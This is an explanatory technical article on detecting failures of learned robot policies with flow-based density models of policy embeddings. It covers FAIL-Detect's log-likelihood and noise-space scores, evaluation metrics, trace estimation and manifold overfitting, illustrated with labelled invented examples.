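# Flow-based density models of robot policy embeddings for failure detection

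## Monitoring a robot with only successful examples

Failure detection for learned robot policies means predicting, while a robot is still working, whether it will fail at its task. A robot policy is a network that maps camera images and joint readings to the robot's next motions. These policies can fold towels and wipe up spills, but they can also fail without warning. *ActProbe* (2026), which introduces one detector, lists failures such as hesitating at critical moments, drifting away from the task, and committing to actions the robot cannot undo. A runtime monitor is a program that runs alongside the policy and raises an alarm early enough for a person or a fallback routine to step in.

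Some monitors use a density model, a network that estimates how common a given input is. Engineers fit the model to features that the policy computes during successful runs. In later runs, the monitor raises an alarm when the model rates the policy's features as uncommon.

### Policies, action chunks and rollouts

Most of these policies come from imitation learning. People perform the task many times, usually by steering the robot, and a network learns to reproduce their actions from the preceding observations. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes the simplest version as supervised regression from observations to actions. The usual training loss, given in *Flow-Based Single-Step Completion for Efficient and Expressive Policy Learning* (2025), is the average of −log π(A | O) over the demonstrations, where π(A | O) measures how probable action A is under the policy after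 observation O. Training therefore makes the demonstrators' actions more probable under the policy.

Plain regression works poorly when a task can be done in more than one way, because it averages the options. In one of Chi and colleagues' tasks, the robot must push a T-shaped block into place and can go around the block on the left or the right. The average of the two paths runs into the block. A diffusion policy avoids this by learning the whole distribution of actions. It generates a motion by starting from random Gaussian numbers and removing noise over a series of steps. Ten steps took 0.1 seconds on a desktop graphics card in the real-robot experiments.

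A flow-matching policy does the same job by instead learning a velocity field, which gives a direction of travel at every point, and following it from a noise sample to an action. *Update-Free On-Policy Steering via Verifiers* (2026) treats the two kinds of policy as mathematically similar enough for its steering methods to apply to both.

Vision-language-action models are larger policies that also take a written instruction. *ACG* (2025) describes the common flow-matching form, which turns several colour images, the joint state and the instruction into a motion. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) tests two vision-language-action models, π0.5, with 3.6 billion parameters, and X-VLA, with 0.9 billion.

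All of these policies output an action chunk, which is a short sequence of future actions. The robot carries out the first part of the chunk, then the policy takes a new observation and produces another chunk. A rollout is one full attempt at the task, and it ends in success or failure.

Chi and colleagues model the distribution of actions given an observation, but they deliberately leave out the distribution of observations because this makes the policy faster and more accurate. The policy will therefore produce a chunk of actions for any input, and π(A | O) gives no estimate of how familiar O is. Estimating that requires a second model. If that model is also a flow, it is a flow over observations, separate from any flow that generates the actions.

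### The observation embedding

Raw images are too large and too full of irrelevant detail to make a convenient input for the second model, so the monitor borrows the policy's own summary of them. The construction is simple. In *Diffusion Policy for Coordinated Control of a Nonholonomic Mobile Base* (2026), a robot that opens doors has three cameras, each giving a colour image of 180 by 240 pixels, or 129,600 numbers. An image network called ResNet-18 reduces each image to a short vector z. The policy joins the three vectors to the robot state s, which gives

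o_t = [z_t⁽¹⁾, z_t⁽²⁾, z_t⁽³⁾, s_t]

at time t. It then stacks the latest few of these vectors into one longer input, O_t. This is the observation embedding.

Researchers usually train the image network together with the policy. Chi and colleagues train theirs this way from scratch, with a separate network for each camera view. The features in O_t are therefore those that helped predict the demonstrators' actions, and the training loss does not reward the network for preserving differences between scenes that call for the same motion.

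*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, the monitor central to this subject, which was built at Toyota Research Institute. Its embedding, O_t, covers the latest two time steps, and its size depends on the task. O_t has 274 numbers in the simulated Square task, where an arm places a square nut on a rod, and 548 in Transport, a simulated task in which two arms pass a hammer between them. On real hardware, it has 4,176 for folding a red towel and 6,732 for standing up a fallen cup and wiping the spill. Estimating a density over 274 numbers is already hard, and the hardware tasks have more than ten times as many.

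### Why the monitor learns from successes

The obvious way to build a failure detector is to collect failures and successes and train a classifier to separate them. Seligmann and colleagues discuss SAFE, for example, a detector for vision-language-action models that learns from both kinds of rollout.

Examples of failure are hard to collect. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, point out that causing failures on purpose endangers the robot and its surroundings. Waiting for them is slow, because a good policy seldom fails. The flow-matching policy that Xu and colleagues trained to move a can between bins failed in about 20 of 1,000 simulated rollouts (98% success). Their towel-folding policy failed in two of 50 real rollouts under familiar conditions (96% success).

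Failures also differ from one another. For a single policy on the Square task, Xu and colleagues show the nut slipping from the gripper early, slipping late, landing on the rod at three different tilts, and never leaving the table. A classifier that has seen five of these may still miss the sixth. They also cite an earlier project in which gathering failure data took roughly 2,000 trajectories and two hours, with the robot resetting itself between attempts. Two hours is manageable for one task, but the time adds up when every new task needs its own collection. Even then, the data may not cover the unknown failure modes that turn up in deployment, which *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) distinguishes from those engineers know beforehand.

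So the monitor learns from successes alone and treats failure as novelty. In *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering*, Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026) call this the one-class approach, in which expert demonstrations define what is normal and any marked deviation counts as an anomaly. The successes can be human demonstrations or the policy's own successful rollouts. Xu and colleagues fit their score to the demonstrations that trained the policy and set the alarm level on successful rollouts. Römer and colleagues use successful rollouts for both purposes, 50 per task in simulation and 10 on real robots. A policy can succeed with motions that no demonstrator made, so the two choices may define normal differently.

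### The assumption underneath

Xu and colleagues justify the approach by saying that "training data naturally consists of successful trajectories, making failed trajectories OOD" (out-of-distribution, meaning not drawn from the distribution that produced the training data). The second half of the sentence does not follow from the first. The lack of failures in the training data reflects how people collected the data, but a monitor of embeddings can work only if failed runs reach embeddings that successful runs do not.

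There is a decent argument that failed rollouts will often produce embeddings unlike those of successful ones, because a policy's errors can compound. A small error puts the robot somewhere slightly unfamiliar, which makes the policy's next prediction worse. If a rollout fails this way, its embeddings should drift away from the successful ones before it ends.

But a robot can succeed in a novel situation or fail in a familiar one. Rolland and colleagues give the example of a fly landing on the table, which is anomalous but harmless. Xu and colleagues trained a policy to wipe spills with white and grey towels, then gave it a green one. With a diffusion policy, the robot still succeeded in 52% of 50 rollouts, so a monitor that flagged every rollout with the green towel would have been wrong about half the time.

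Conversely, Seligmann and colleagues note that a policy can fail by generating inconsistent actions while nothing in the scene looks unusual. Rolland and colleagues mention a robot that must press buttons in a set order. If it presses them in the wrong order, each frame may still look like one from a correct run. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) divides failures into erratic ones and failures of task progression. The second kind is hard to detect with any monitor that evaluates each moment separately. For example, a gripper that hovers over a nut for a minute produces only embeddings that a successful gripper would also produce in a second.

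Römer and colleagues test failure scores by sorting rollouts into four groups, according to whether the robot succeeded and whether the conditions were familiar. Successes under familiar conditions are easy to separate from failures under unfamiliar ones, but a good score must also rate failures under familiar conditions as worse than successes under unfamiliar ones.

### Measuring a monitor

A monitor can miss a failure or raise a false alarm during a successful rollout, and the standard measures count these errors separately. The table shows nine invented rollouts of 100 steps each. The monitor computes a score at every step, with higher scores more suspicious, and raises an alarm the first time the score passes 6.0.

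| Invented rollout | Outcome | Highest score | Step where the task goes wrong | Step of first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | success | 2.1 | – | none |
| B | success | 3.4 | – | none |
| C | success | 4.0 | – | none |
| D | success | 5.2 | – | none |
| E | success | 7.5 | – | 40 |
| F | failure | 9.8 | 35 | 30 |
| G | failure | 8.1 | 55 | 60 |
| H | failure | 6.6 | 50 | 90 |
| I | failure | 3.0 | 45 | none |

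The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of failed rollouts that the monitor flags (here three of four, or 75%). The false alarm rate is the share of successful rollouts that it flags (one of five, or 20%). Many papers instead report the true negative rate, which is one minus the false alarm rate (80%). Balanced accuracy is the mean of the true positive and true negative rates (77.5%). For comparison, the best FAIL-Detect scores average about 76% in simulation.

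Balanced accuracy corrects for the high score that plain accuracy gives a useless monitor when failures are rare. If 98 of 100 rollouts succeed, a monitor that never raises an alarm has an accuracy of 98% but a balanced accuracy of 50%. Two of these groups also use the term "weighted accuracy", but their formulas assign the weights in opposite ways. Rolland and colleagues weight the true negative rate by the share of normal samples, which gives plain accuracy. The formula in Xu and colleagues' paper weights the detection rate by the share of successes. The monitor that never raises an alarm scores 0.98 on the first and 0.02 on the second.

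All these figures depend on the alarm level. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) removes that dependence. The curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate for every possible alarm level. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting half. In the table, the failure scores higher in 15 of the 20 such pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scores would give 0.5 on average. Rolland and colleagues compute AUROC over single frames, each with its own label, so their values are not comparable with a figure for whole rollouts.

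To measure speed, Xu and colleagues report detection time, counted from the start of the rollout. Römer and colleagues divide this time by the maximum length of the task and average only over failures that the monitor caught. Rollouts F, G and H give 0.30, 0.60 and 0.90, with a mean of 0.60. Detection delay in the stricter sense is counted from the step where the task goes wrong. By that measure, the three alarms come 5 steps early, 5 steps late and 40 steps late. The difference matters because a detection time of 0.60 may result from a slow monitor or from a task that tends to go wrong in its second half.

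A monitor can also achieve a good detection time without being useful. Römer and colleagues observe that flagging every rollout at the first step gives a perfect time, while waiting until the last step tends to give high accuracy but no useful warning. They propose timestep-wise accuracy, which counts a caught failure as one minus its detection time instead of one. The invented monitor scores 0.55 on this metric, compared with 0.50 for a monitor that always raises the alarm immediately or one that never raises it.

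### Density in one dimension

It remains to say what "uncommon" means. Suppose a monitor watches a single number, the height of the gripper above the table when it closes, and suppose that in successful runs this height follows a Gaussian distribution with a mean of 10 cm and a standard deviation of 2 cm. The probability density at height x is

p(x) = (1 / (2√(2π))) · exp(−(x − 10)² / 8).

Suppose the gripper closes at 11 cm in one new run, where the density is 0.176 per centimetre, and at 16 cm in another, where the density is 0.0022. The log-likelihood is the natural logarithm of the density, which is −1.74 for the first run and −6.11 for the second. The difference of about 4.4 means the density is about 79 times as high at the first height as at the second. If the monitor uses the negative log-likelihood as its score, the second run scores higher and is therefore more suspicious.

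A density has to be multiplied by a width to give a probability. The chance of closing within a one-millimetre band around 11 cm is about 0.176 × 0.1, or 1.8%. Densities also change with the unit of measurement. In metres, the density at the same height is 17.6 and its logarithm is +2.87. A single log-likelihood therefore means little, but the difference in log-likelihood between the two runs is the same in both units, and the monitor relies on such comparisons.

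With 274 or 6,732 numbers instead of one, the principle is the same, but nobody can write down the right formula, so a network has to learn it. Low density may mean only that something has changed, as with the green towel, and not that the robot is failing. A failing robot's embeddings can also have high density, for two different reasons. They may be common in successful runs, as with the hovering gripper, and then even a perfect density model would miss the failure. Or they may be new, and the learned model may rate them as common anyway. Rolland and colleagues note that normalizing flows, one of the main types of density model, often make this mistake with anomalous images. Whether they also make it with policy embeddings depends on the learned model, and collecting successful rollouts more carefully won't settle the question.

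## Normalizing flows and the exact log-likelihood score

A normalizing flow is an invertible network that learns a density by mapping each embedding x to a vector z of the same dimension. Engineers train it so that the vectors from successful runs look like draws from a standard Gaussian, called the base distribution. (From here on, z means this noise vector, not the image features of the previous section.) The density at x depends on the Gaussian density at z, which has a simple formula, and on how much the network stretches or squeezes the space around x.

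### Change of variables

The gripper heights from the previous section, with their mean of 10 cm and standard deviation of 2 cm, show how this works. The map z = (x − 10)/2 turns them into a standard Gaussian. A narrow band of heights with width dx becomes a band with width dz = dx/2. The same runs fall in both bands, so the two have equal probability:

p(x) · dx = p(z) · dz, and therefore p(x) = p(z) · |dz/dx|.

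At 11 cm, z is 0.5. The standard Gaussian density there is 0.352, and halving it gives 0.176 per centimetre, the value found earlier.

With d numbers instead of one, the band becomes a small box, and the network turns it into a small slanted box. The ratio of the two volumes is the absolute determinant of the Jacobian, the d-by-d matrix of derivatives ∂zᵢ/∂xⱼ. Taking logarithms gives the change-of-variables formula:

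log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det ∂z/∂x|.

The base term, log p(z), equals −½‖z‖² − (d/2) log 2π, so it depends only on how far z lies from the origin. The volume term, log |det ∂z/∂x|, is positive where the network expands space and negative where it contracts it. Training adjusts the network to raise the average log-likelihood of the data, which requires balancing the two terms. A network that squeezed every embedding towards the origin would push the base term towards its maximum, but the volume term would fall towards minus infinity.

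This log-likelihood is exact because the formula gives the model's density without approximation, but that density can still be a poor match for the true density of the embeddings.

The determinant takes the most computation. For a general d-by-d matrix, the number of operations grows with d³, which is about 21 million for the Square task (d = 274) and 300 billion for the spill task (d = 6,732).

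### One coupling layer

Dinh, Sohl-Dickstein and Bengio (2016), in *Density estimation using Real NVP*, avoid this cost by building the network from layers whose determinants are trivial. An affine coupling layer works in four steps:

1. Split the input x into two parts, x₁ and x₂.
2. Feed x₁ to an ordinary neural network, which outputs a log-scale a(x₁) and a shift b(x₁) for each number in x₂.
3. Leave x₁ as it is, y₁ = x₁, and transform the rest: y₂ = x₂ · exp(a(x₁)) + b(x₁).
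4. Add up the log-scales. The sum is the layer's volume term.

The last step works because y₁ does not depend on x₂, which makes the Jacobian triangular. Its determinant is therefore the product of its diagonal entries, which are ones followed by the scales exp(a). The derivatives of a and b with respect to x₁ do not affect the determinant, so the network that computes a and b can be arbitrarily complex. The layer is also easy to invert, because x₁ is unchanged and can be used to recompute a and b, which give x₂ = (y₂ − b) · exp(−a).

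A single coupling layer leaves half of its input unchanged, so Dinh and colleagues stack many layers and swap the halves between them. The total volume term is the sum of the layers' terms. *Glow* (2018) combines coupling layers with a rescaling of each channel and a learned linear mixing of channels. The determinants of both operations are also easy to compute.

In an invented example, a flow has one coupling layer and two inputs. When x₁ is 1, the layer's network outputs a scale of 2 and a shift of −2. When x₁ is −1, it outputs a scale of 0.5 and a shift of 0.5.

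| Invented input (x₁, x₂) | Scale | Shift | z | Base term | Volume term | log p(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 1) | 2 | −2 | (1, 0) | −2.338 | +0.693 | −1.645 |
| B: (1, 2) | 2 | −2 | (1, 2) | −4.338 | +0.693 | −3.645 |
| C: (−1, −1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | (−1, 0) | −2.338 | −0.693 | −3.031 |

A and B have the same volume term, but B is less likely because the flow maps it farther from the origin. B's log-likelihood is 2 lower, so its density is about 7.4 times lower. A and C land at the same distance from the origin, but A's density is four times as high because the flow doubles areas around A and halves them around C. A score based only on the length of z would be the same for A and C.

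Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) point out in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* that a large scale raises the volume term but also pushes z away from zero, unless the shift cancels most of x₂. Such a flow therefore learns to predict one part of the input from the other, and the likelihood is high when it can do so.

### Replacing layers with a differential equation

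Coupling layers limit the architecture. Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, remove most of that limit by letting the number of layers go to infinity while each layer's effect shrinks to nothing. The result is a continuous normalizing flow, in which a network v gives a velocity at every point x and flow time s:

dx/ds = v(x, s).

An embedding x starts at s = 0 and follows the velocity v until s = 1, where its position is the noise vector z. If v is smooth enough (Lipschitz continuous), two paths never meet, so the map from x to z is automatically invertible.

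The determinant also gets simpler. Over a short step of length h, the point x moves to x + h·v. The Jacobian of this step is I + hJ, where J holds the derivatives of v, and for small h its determinant is 1 + h·tr(J), plus terms that vanish faster than h. Here tr(J) is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries ∂vᵢ/∂xᵢ. This sum is also known as the divergence of v, and it measures how fast neighbouring points spread apart. The logarithm of the determinant is thus about h·tr(J), and adding up all the steps gives

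log p(x) = log p(z) + ∫₀¹ div v(x(s), s) ds.

The gripper example gives a quick check. If h = x − 10 is the height relative to the mean and the velocity is −0.693·h, the flow halves h over one unit of time, so 11 cm again maps to 0.5. The divergence is −0.693 everywhere, so its integral over that time is also −0.693. Adding the base term of −1.044 gives −1.74, as before. *Neural Flows* (2021) proves the same agreement between trace and determinant for any linear velocity field. Some papers run the flow from noise to data, which puts a minus sign in front of the integral.

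A numerical solver approximates the path by evaluating v many times. *FFJORD* (Grathwohl, Chen and colleagues, 2018) needed roughly 70 to 100 evaluations even for two-dimensional toy data. The formula is exact, but the accuracy of the computed score is limited by the accuracy of both the solver and the computed divergence.

### Estimating the divergence with random probes

The trace of J is a sum of only d numbers, but automatic differentiation does not compute the diagonal of J directly. According to *Divergence-Suppressing Couplings for Rectified Flow* (2026), the exact divergence takes d backward passes through the network. With 100 solver evaluations, a single embedding would need 27,400 backward passes in the Square task and 673,200 in the spill task, and the monitor has to score a new embedding every time the robot replans.

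Grathwohl and colleagues use a shortcut called the Hutchinson estimator. Draw a random vector ε whose entries are +1 or −1 with equal probability, and compute εᵀJε. Written out, this is

εᵀJε = Σᵢ Jᵢᵢ εᵢ² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Jᵢⱼ εᵢ εⱼ.

Every εᵢ² is 1, so the first sum is exactly the trace. The products in the other sum are equally likely to be positive or negative, so they average to zero. One backward pass gives εᵀJ, whatever the dimension, and multiplying that by ε gives the trace estimate, εᵀJε.

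Suppose J has rows (1, 2) and (2, 3), so its trace is 4. The probe (1, 1) gives an estimate of 8 and the probe (1, −1) gives 0. These average to the correct trace, but each is off by 4. For a symmetric J, the variance of a single-probe estimate is twice the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries, which is 16 here. *Riemannian Continuous Normalizing Flows* (2020) compares this with Gaussian probes, for which the variance also includes the diagonal entries and would be 36 here. Averaging the estimates from m independent probes divides the variance by m.

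In high dimensions, the noise in the estimate depends on the size of the off-diagonal entries, of which there are nearly d². If each has size 0.01, an estimate from one probe has a standard deviation of 3.9 with 274 dimensions, almost as large as the gap of 4.4 between the ordinary and the suspicious gripper height. With 6,732 dimensions, the standard deviation is 95. Reducing it to 1 would take about 9,000 probes, more than the 6,732 backward passes of the exact calculation.

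The assumption of equally large entries is pessimistic. In the analysis in *Divergence-Suppressing Couplings for Rectified Flow*, the variance grows in proportion to d rather than d², which would make the standard deviation in the larger task about 19. Grathwohl and colleagues report a much smaller error for their models of MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 784 and 3,072 numbers per image, with the estimator adding a variance of less than 10⁻⁴ to the log-likelihood over the validation set. However, this figure appears to be for the average over thousands of images, where individual errors largely cancel, whereas a robot monitor has to judge one embedding at a time.

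Unbiased noise can also harm a monitor, because a single high score is enough to raise an alarm. The highest of 100 noisy scores tends to lie above the highest of the 100 true ones. Engineers then have to raise the threshold to limit false alarms, so the monitor misses more failures. Grathwohl and colleagues keep one probe fixed while the solver follows a path, so that the equation stays deterministic. Reusing that probe for every embedding would make the scores repeatable, but each score would still contain an error that depends on the embedding's Jacobian.

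Several methods can improve on Hutchinson's estimator. If the velocity network has a hidden layer narrower than its input, Grathwohl and colleagues compute the same trace from a smaller matrix, which may reduce the variance. *Hutch++* (Meyer, Musco and colleagues, 2020) first finds a low-rank approximation of the matrix, computes its trace exactly, and uses random probes only for the remainder. For a relative error of ε, Hutch++ needs on the order of 1/ε matrix-vector products, while Hutchinson's estimator needs 1/ε². Ignoring constants, a 1% error takes 100 products instead of 10,000. This guarantee holds for positive semidefinite matrices, and the Jacobian of a velocity field is usually not one, although Meyer and colleagues also prove weaker bounds for general square matrices. *Optimal Stochastic Trace Estimation in Generative Modeling* (2025) applies the method to generative models. *Neural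 Networks with Cheap Differential Operators* (2019) instead restricts the network so that the exact trace takes little computation, and reports better results than FFJORD with random probes.

### lopO, the log-likelihood score for robots

Xu and colleagues turn this into a failure score called lopO. They fit a continuous flow to the observation embeddings O_t from the demonstrations and compute log p(O_t) for each new embedding with Chen and colleagues' formula. The score is the negative log-likelihood:

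lopO(O_t) = −log p(O_t).

The flow network has the same architecture as the policy network, but it is four times smaller in simulation and the same size on the real robots. Xu and colleagues train it for 500 epochs with batches of 128 in simulation and for 2,000 epochs with batches of 512 on hardware, using the Adam optimizer with a constant learning rate of 0.0001. They do not state whether they compute the divergence exactly or with random probes, or how many solver steps they take. Given the arithmetic above, both details are important for interpreting lopO's results.

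FAIL-Detect lists lopO as an adaptation of JKO-iFlow, a continuous flow that Xu, Cheng and Xie (2022) developed for likelihood estimation and sampling in *Normalizing flow neural networks by JKO scheme*. JKO-iFlow trains a chain of blocks one at a time, with a loss that contains the divergence integral and a penalty on how far each block moves the data. Training therefore directly shapes the integral used to compute the density. But FAIL-Detect also says that lopO shares its flow with logpZO, the score based on the noise vector, and it describes training that flow by flow matching, which regresses on velocities and has no divergence term in the loss.

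A network can have accurate velocities but inaccurate derivatives. An error of 0.01·sin(100x) in one coordinate changes the velocity by at most 0.01 but the derivative by as much as 1. Summed over 274 coordinates, such errors could easily outweigh the differences a monitor is meant to detect. It is unknown whether they do in FAIL-Detect's flows.

Xu and colleagues expected lopO to be weaker than logpZO because only lopO includes the integrated divergence, which is hard to estimate in high dimensions. Overall, logpZO was indeed their best score. Their explanation is plausible for the hardware tasks. I find it less convincing for Square, Can and Toolhang, where computing the divergence exactly takes 274 backward passes per solver step. That is slow but possible, at least offline, and would show whether the estimate is to blame. We can't tell from the published comparison whether lopO did worse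 because the divergence estimate was noisy or because the learned density was itself poor.

### When the data lie on a thin surface

The density itself may be unreliable, because the formula assumes that embeddings fill all d dimensions, and they probably do not. In the Square task, O_t joins two consecutive time steps of 137 numbers each. When the robot moves slowly, the two halves are nearly equal, so the data lie close to a surface with far fewer than 274 dimensions. Regularities within each half, such as image features that always change together, would reduce the number of dimensions further.

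A density can grow without bound on such a surface. Let σ be the standard deviation of the data in one direction perpendicular to the surface. A flow has to stretch that direction by a factor of 1/σ to match a standard Gaussian, which adds log(1/σ) to the volume term. Each tenfold reduction in σ adds 2.3 to the log-likelihood, or 315 if all 137 thin directions shrink by the same factor. As σ approaches zero, the log-likelihood of every training point goes to infinity.

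*Diagnosing and Fixing Manifold Overfitting in Deep Generative Models* (Loaiza-Ganem, Ross et al., 2022) shows why this makes the density useless as a measure of what is common. In its simplest example, the data take only two values, −1 with probability 0.3 and +1 with probability 0.7. The model places a narrow Gaussian bump on each value and has to learn the weights. Using the wrong weights, 0.8 and 0.2, lowers the average log-likelihood by 0.58, but halving the width of the bumps raises it by 0.69. A model that wrongly treats −1 as the more common value can therefore score higher than the correct model by using narrower bumps, however narrow the correct model's bumps are.

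They prove that the same can happen on any smooth surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it. For every smooth distribution on the surface, whether or not it matches the data's, there is a sequence of models that approaches it while their density goes to infinity everywhere on the surface and to zero away from it. They call the result manifold overfitting, because maximum likelihood finds the surface (the manifold) but not the distribution on it.

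A failure monitor that uses this score can therefore raise false alarms and miss real failures. If the learned surface has a thickness (one standard deviation) of 0.001, a harmless change in lighting that moves an embedding 0.01 away from it is a shift of ten standard deviations, which lowers the log-likelihood by 50. A rare and dangerous embedding that stays on the surface may get a higher density than a common one.

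The theorem concerns maximum-likelihood training. Flow matching does not reward narrow spikes in this way, but a flow that fits thin data well must still stretch the thin directions by the same large factors. This makes its divergence large, and can make errors in estimating that divergence large too.

One remedy is to add noise to the training data. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 in every direction gives the surface at least that thickness, which limits how high the density can go. Kirichenko and colleagues similarly add uniform noise to the whole-number pixel values of images to prevent pathological solutions. But the right amount of noise is hard to choose. Too little leaves the density sharply peaked and difficult to learn, while too much blurs differences that matter, such as a nut that has slipped by a few millimetres. In Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues' experiments, simply adding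 Gaussian noise did not prevent manifold overfitting.

Their own solution first uses an encoder to compress the data to about as many dimensions as the surface has, then trains a density model on the compressed vectors. They prove that this recovers the true distribution given enough capacity and unlimited data. However, the encoder can map an embedding far from the surface to the same compressed vector as a normal one, and the density model would then give both the same score. To catch such cases, a monitor would also need to reconstruct the embedding from the compressed vector and measure the error. Xu and colleagues describe neither added noise nor dimension reduction for lopO.

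### NatPN: from density to evidence

*Natural Posterior Network* (Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues, 2021) introduces NatPN, which uses an encoder to compress each input into a short vector and a flow to estimate that vector's density. Multiplying the density by a fixed constant gives the evidence n, which acts like a number of previous observations. NatPN then averages the network's prediction with a cautious default prediction, giving the network's prediction a weight of n. Training NatPN this way needs class labels, so in FAIL-Detect, Xu and colleagues sort the embeddings into 64 clusters and train NatPN, with 16 flow layers, to predict the cluster. Suppose the default gives each cluster a probability of 1/64 and counts as one observation, and the network gives one cluster a probability of 0.9. With n = 9, the combined probability is 0.81. With n = 0.1, it falls to 0.10, much closer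 to the default. Charpentier and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the evidence goes to zero as almost any input is scaled up towards infinity. The theorem gives no guarantee for finite changes to an embedding, such as those caused by a dropped hammer or a green towel.

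## Flow matching and the noise-space score

Flow matching trains a flow by ordinary regression, without solving a differential equation or computing a divergence. FAIL-Detect uses a flow trained this way to map an embedding to a noise vector, and its logpZO score treats a long vector as a sign of failure. Xu and colleagues describe finding that vector either by following the flow from s = 0 to s = 1 or by taking a single step. With a perfectly trained network, the full path gives a sensible measure of novelty, but the single step gives zero for every embedding.

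### Training by regression

Each training example takes three steps:

1. Take an embedding O from the demonstrations and draw a noise vector Z of the same dimension from a standard Gaussian.
2. Choose a flow time s between 0 and 1 and mix the two: x = O + s(Z − O).
3. Give x and s to the network f, and adjust its weights to reduce the squared distance between f(x, s) and Z − O.

The target, Z − O, is the constant velocity that would move O to Z in a straight line over one unit of flow time. Flow-matching policies learn the same way, but with action chunks instead of embeddings.

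The network can't match every target, because different pairs can produce the same mixture. In one dimension, O = 3 and Z = −1 give x = 2 at s = 0.25, with a target of −4. But O = 2.5 and Z = 0.5 also give x = 2 at s = 0.25, and their target is −2. Under squared error, the best output is the average of all targets that go with the same input, weighted by how probable they are:

f*(x, s) = E[Z − O | x, s].

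If the embeddings follow a Gaussian with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5, this average is −1.85 at x = 2 and s = 0.25. Following the average velocities from s = 0 to s = 1 turns the distribution of embeddings into a standard Gaussian. Because training pairs each embedding with many values of Z, an embedding does not end up at any particular one of them.

### Two definitions of logpZO

Whichever way the noise vector z is computed, the score is its squared length:

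logpZO(O) = ‖z‖².

A long z is improbable under the Gaussian, so this score keeps the base term of the change-of-variables formula and drops the volume term.

In the main text of their paper, Xu and colleagues start at O and integrate f over the whole unit interval. This is full inversion, the same path that lopO needs. In their Appendix A, which explains the score step by step, they instead evaluate the network once:

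z = O + f(O, 0).

With a well-trained flow, full inversion maps an in-distribution embedding to something close to a sample from a standard Gaussian. The single step does not, although the appendix describes this z that way.

It is unclear from their two descriptions which version produced the reported results, and the timing is only weak evidence. On an A6000 graphics card, logpZO took 0.04 seconds per time step in the Square task and 0.033 seconds in Transport. A hundred network evaluations in 0.04 seconds would allow 0.4 milliseconds for each, which is very fast for a network of this kind, but the timing can't distinguish one evaluation from five. Anyone reusing the score should check the code, linked from the project page of Xu and colleagues, to see whether the scoring function calls the network once or in a loop.

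### Why the ideal one-step score is zero

At s = 0 the mixture contains no noise, so the network's input is O itself. Training pairs this same input with many independent noise vectors, and nothing in O helps to predict which one comes up. The best output is therefore the average target:

f*(O, 0) = E[Z] − O = −O.

The one-step estimate is then O − O = 0. This holds for any distribution of embeddings, so an ideal network gives both common and rare embeddings a score of zero. Xu and colleagues do not discuss this result, which is derived here from their training objective.

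For a Gaussian with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5, full inversion subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. The point 4 therefore maps to z = 4 and scores 16, while an ordinary point such as 2.5 maps to z = 1 and scores 1. The single step instead uses f*(4, 0) = −4 and f*(2.5, 0) = −2.5, so both points score 0.

The ideal field just after s = 0 shows what information a single step could carry. Because Z − x = (1 − s)(Z − O), the ideal velocity is

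f*(x, s) = (E[Z | x, s] − x) / (1 − s).

*The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* (Rao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the reversed version of this formula for flows that generate robot actions. Its flow runs from noise to data, so the velocity points towards the expected action instead of the expected noise.

Tweedie's formula, a standard result about data with added Gaussian noise, gives the expected noise as E[Z | x, s] = −s∇log p_s(x). Here p_s is the density of the mixtures at time s, and ∇log p_s(x) is the slope of its logarithm, a vector that points in the direction of fastest increase. Substituting this gives, for 0 < s < 1,

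f*(x, s) = −(x + s∇log p_s(x)) / (1 − s).

A single step from time s to time 1 lands on x + (1 − s)·f*(x, s), which equals −s∇log p_s(x). The squared length of this endpoint is s²‖∇log p_s(x)‖². The value of the density does not appear in this expression, which shrinks to zero as s does.

At s = 0.01, the point 4 scores 0.0068 and the point 2.5 scores 0.00045. The order is right, because the log-density of a Gaussian gets steeper with distance from the mean. With other distributions the order can be wrong. For example, if the data form two separate groups, the slope is zero at the peak of each group and also at the point of lowest density between them.

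### Why trained networks still react to novel embeddings

At s = 0, a trained network outputs −O + e(O), where e(O) is its error in fitting the ideal output −O. The one-step estimate is then e(O), and the score is ‖e(O)‖². One-step logpZO is therefore the squared error of a network trained on noisy targets to output the negative of its input.

Xu and colleagues found that logpZO rises sharply when the nut slips out of the gripper or the two arms drop the hammer. If they used the one-step version, the fitting error must have been larger on the embeddings from those moments.

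The first is a lack of training data. For small s, every training input lies close to a demonstrated embedding. In the Square task, which has 274 dimensions, the noise at s = 0.01 has a typical length of about 0.01 × √274, or 0.17. If a slipped nut moves the embedding much farther than that from every demonstration, training at this flow time never penalised the network's output there, so the output depends on how the network extrapolates. It may still be close to −O, but the training loss doesn't ensure it.

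Rao and colleagues' visualisations support this explanation. They fine-tuned π0.5 on simulated tabletop tasks and plotted the velocity field that generates its actions. When the robot was reaching to grasp a mug, the paths ran nearly straight from noise to a tight cluster of actions. Under unfamiliar conditions, such as an unexpected collision, the field became chaotic and the paths curved sharply. Rao and colleagues attribute this to extrapolation beyond the training data. Their flow generates actions conditioned on the observation, so it provides only indirect evidence about a flow over embeddings. Flow-matching policies do not output an estimate of their epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that comes from missing data. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Vision-Language-Action Models* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) derives a method for measuring it.

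The second reason is that embeddings probably lie on a thin surface. Suppose that in one direction the successful embeddings have mean 0 and a standard deviation of only 0.01, and a new embedding is at 0.1, ten standard deviations out. The ideal single-step noise estimate in that direction is 0 at s = 0, 0.99 at s = 0.001, 5.05 at s = 0.01, and 0.99 again at s = 0.1. To fit this, the network's output would have to change abruptly between s = 0 and s = 0.01, where only 1% of the training examples fall if training draws s uniformly.

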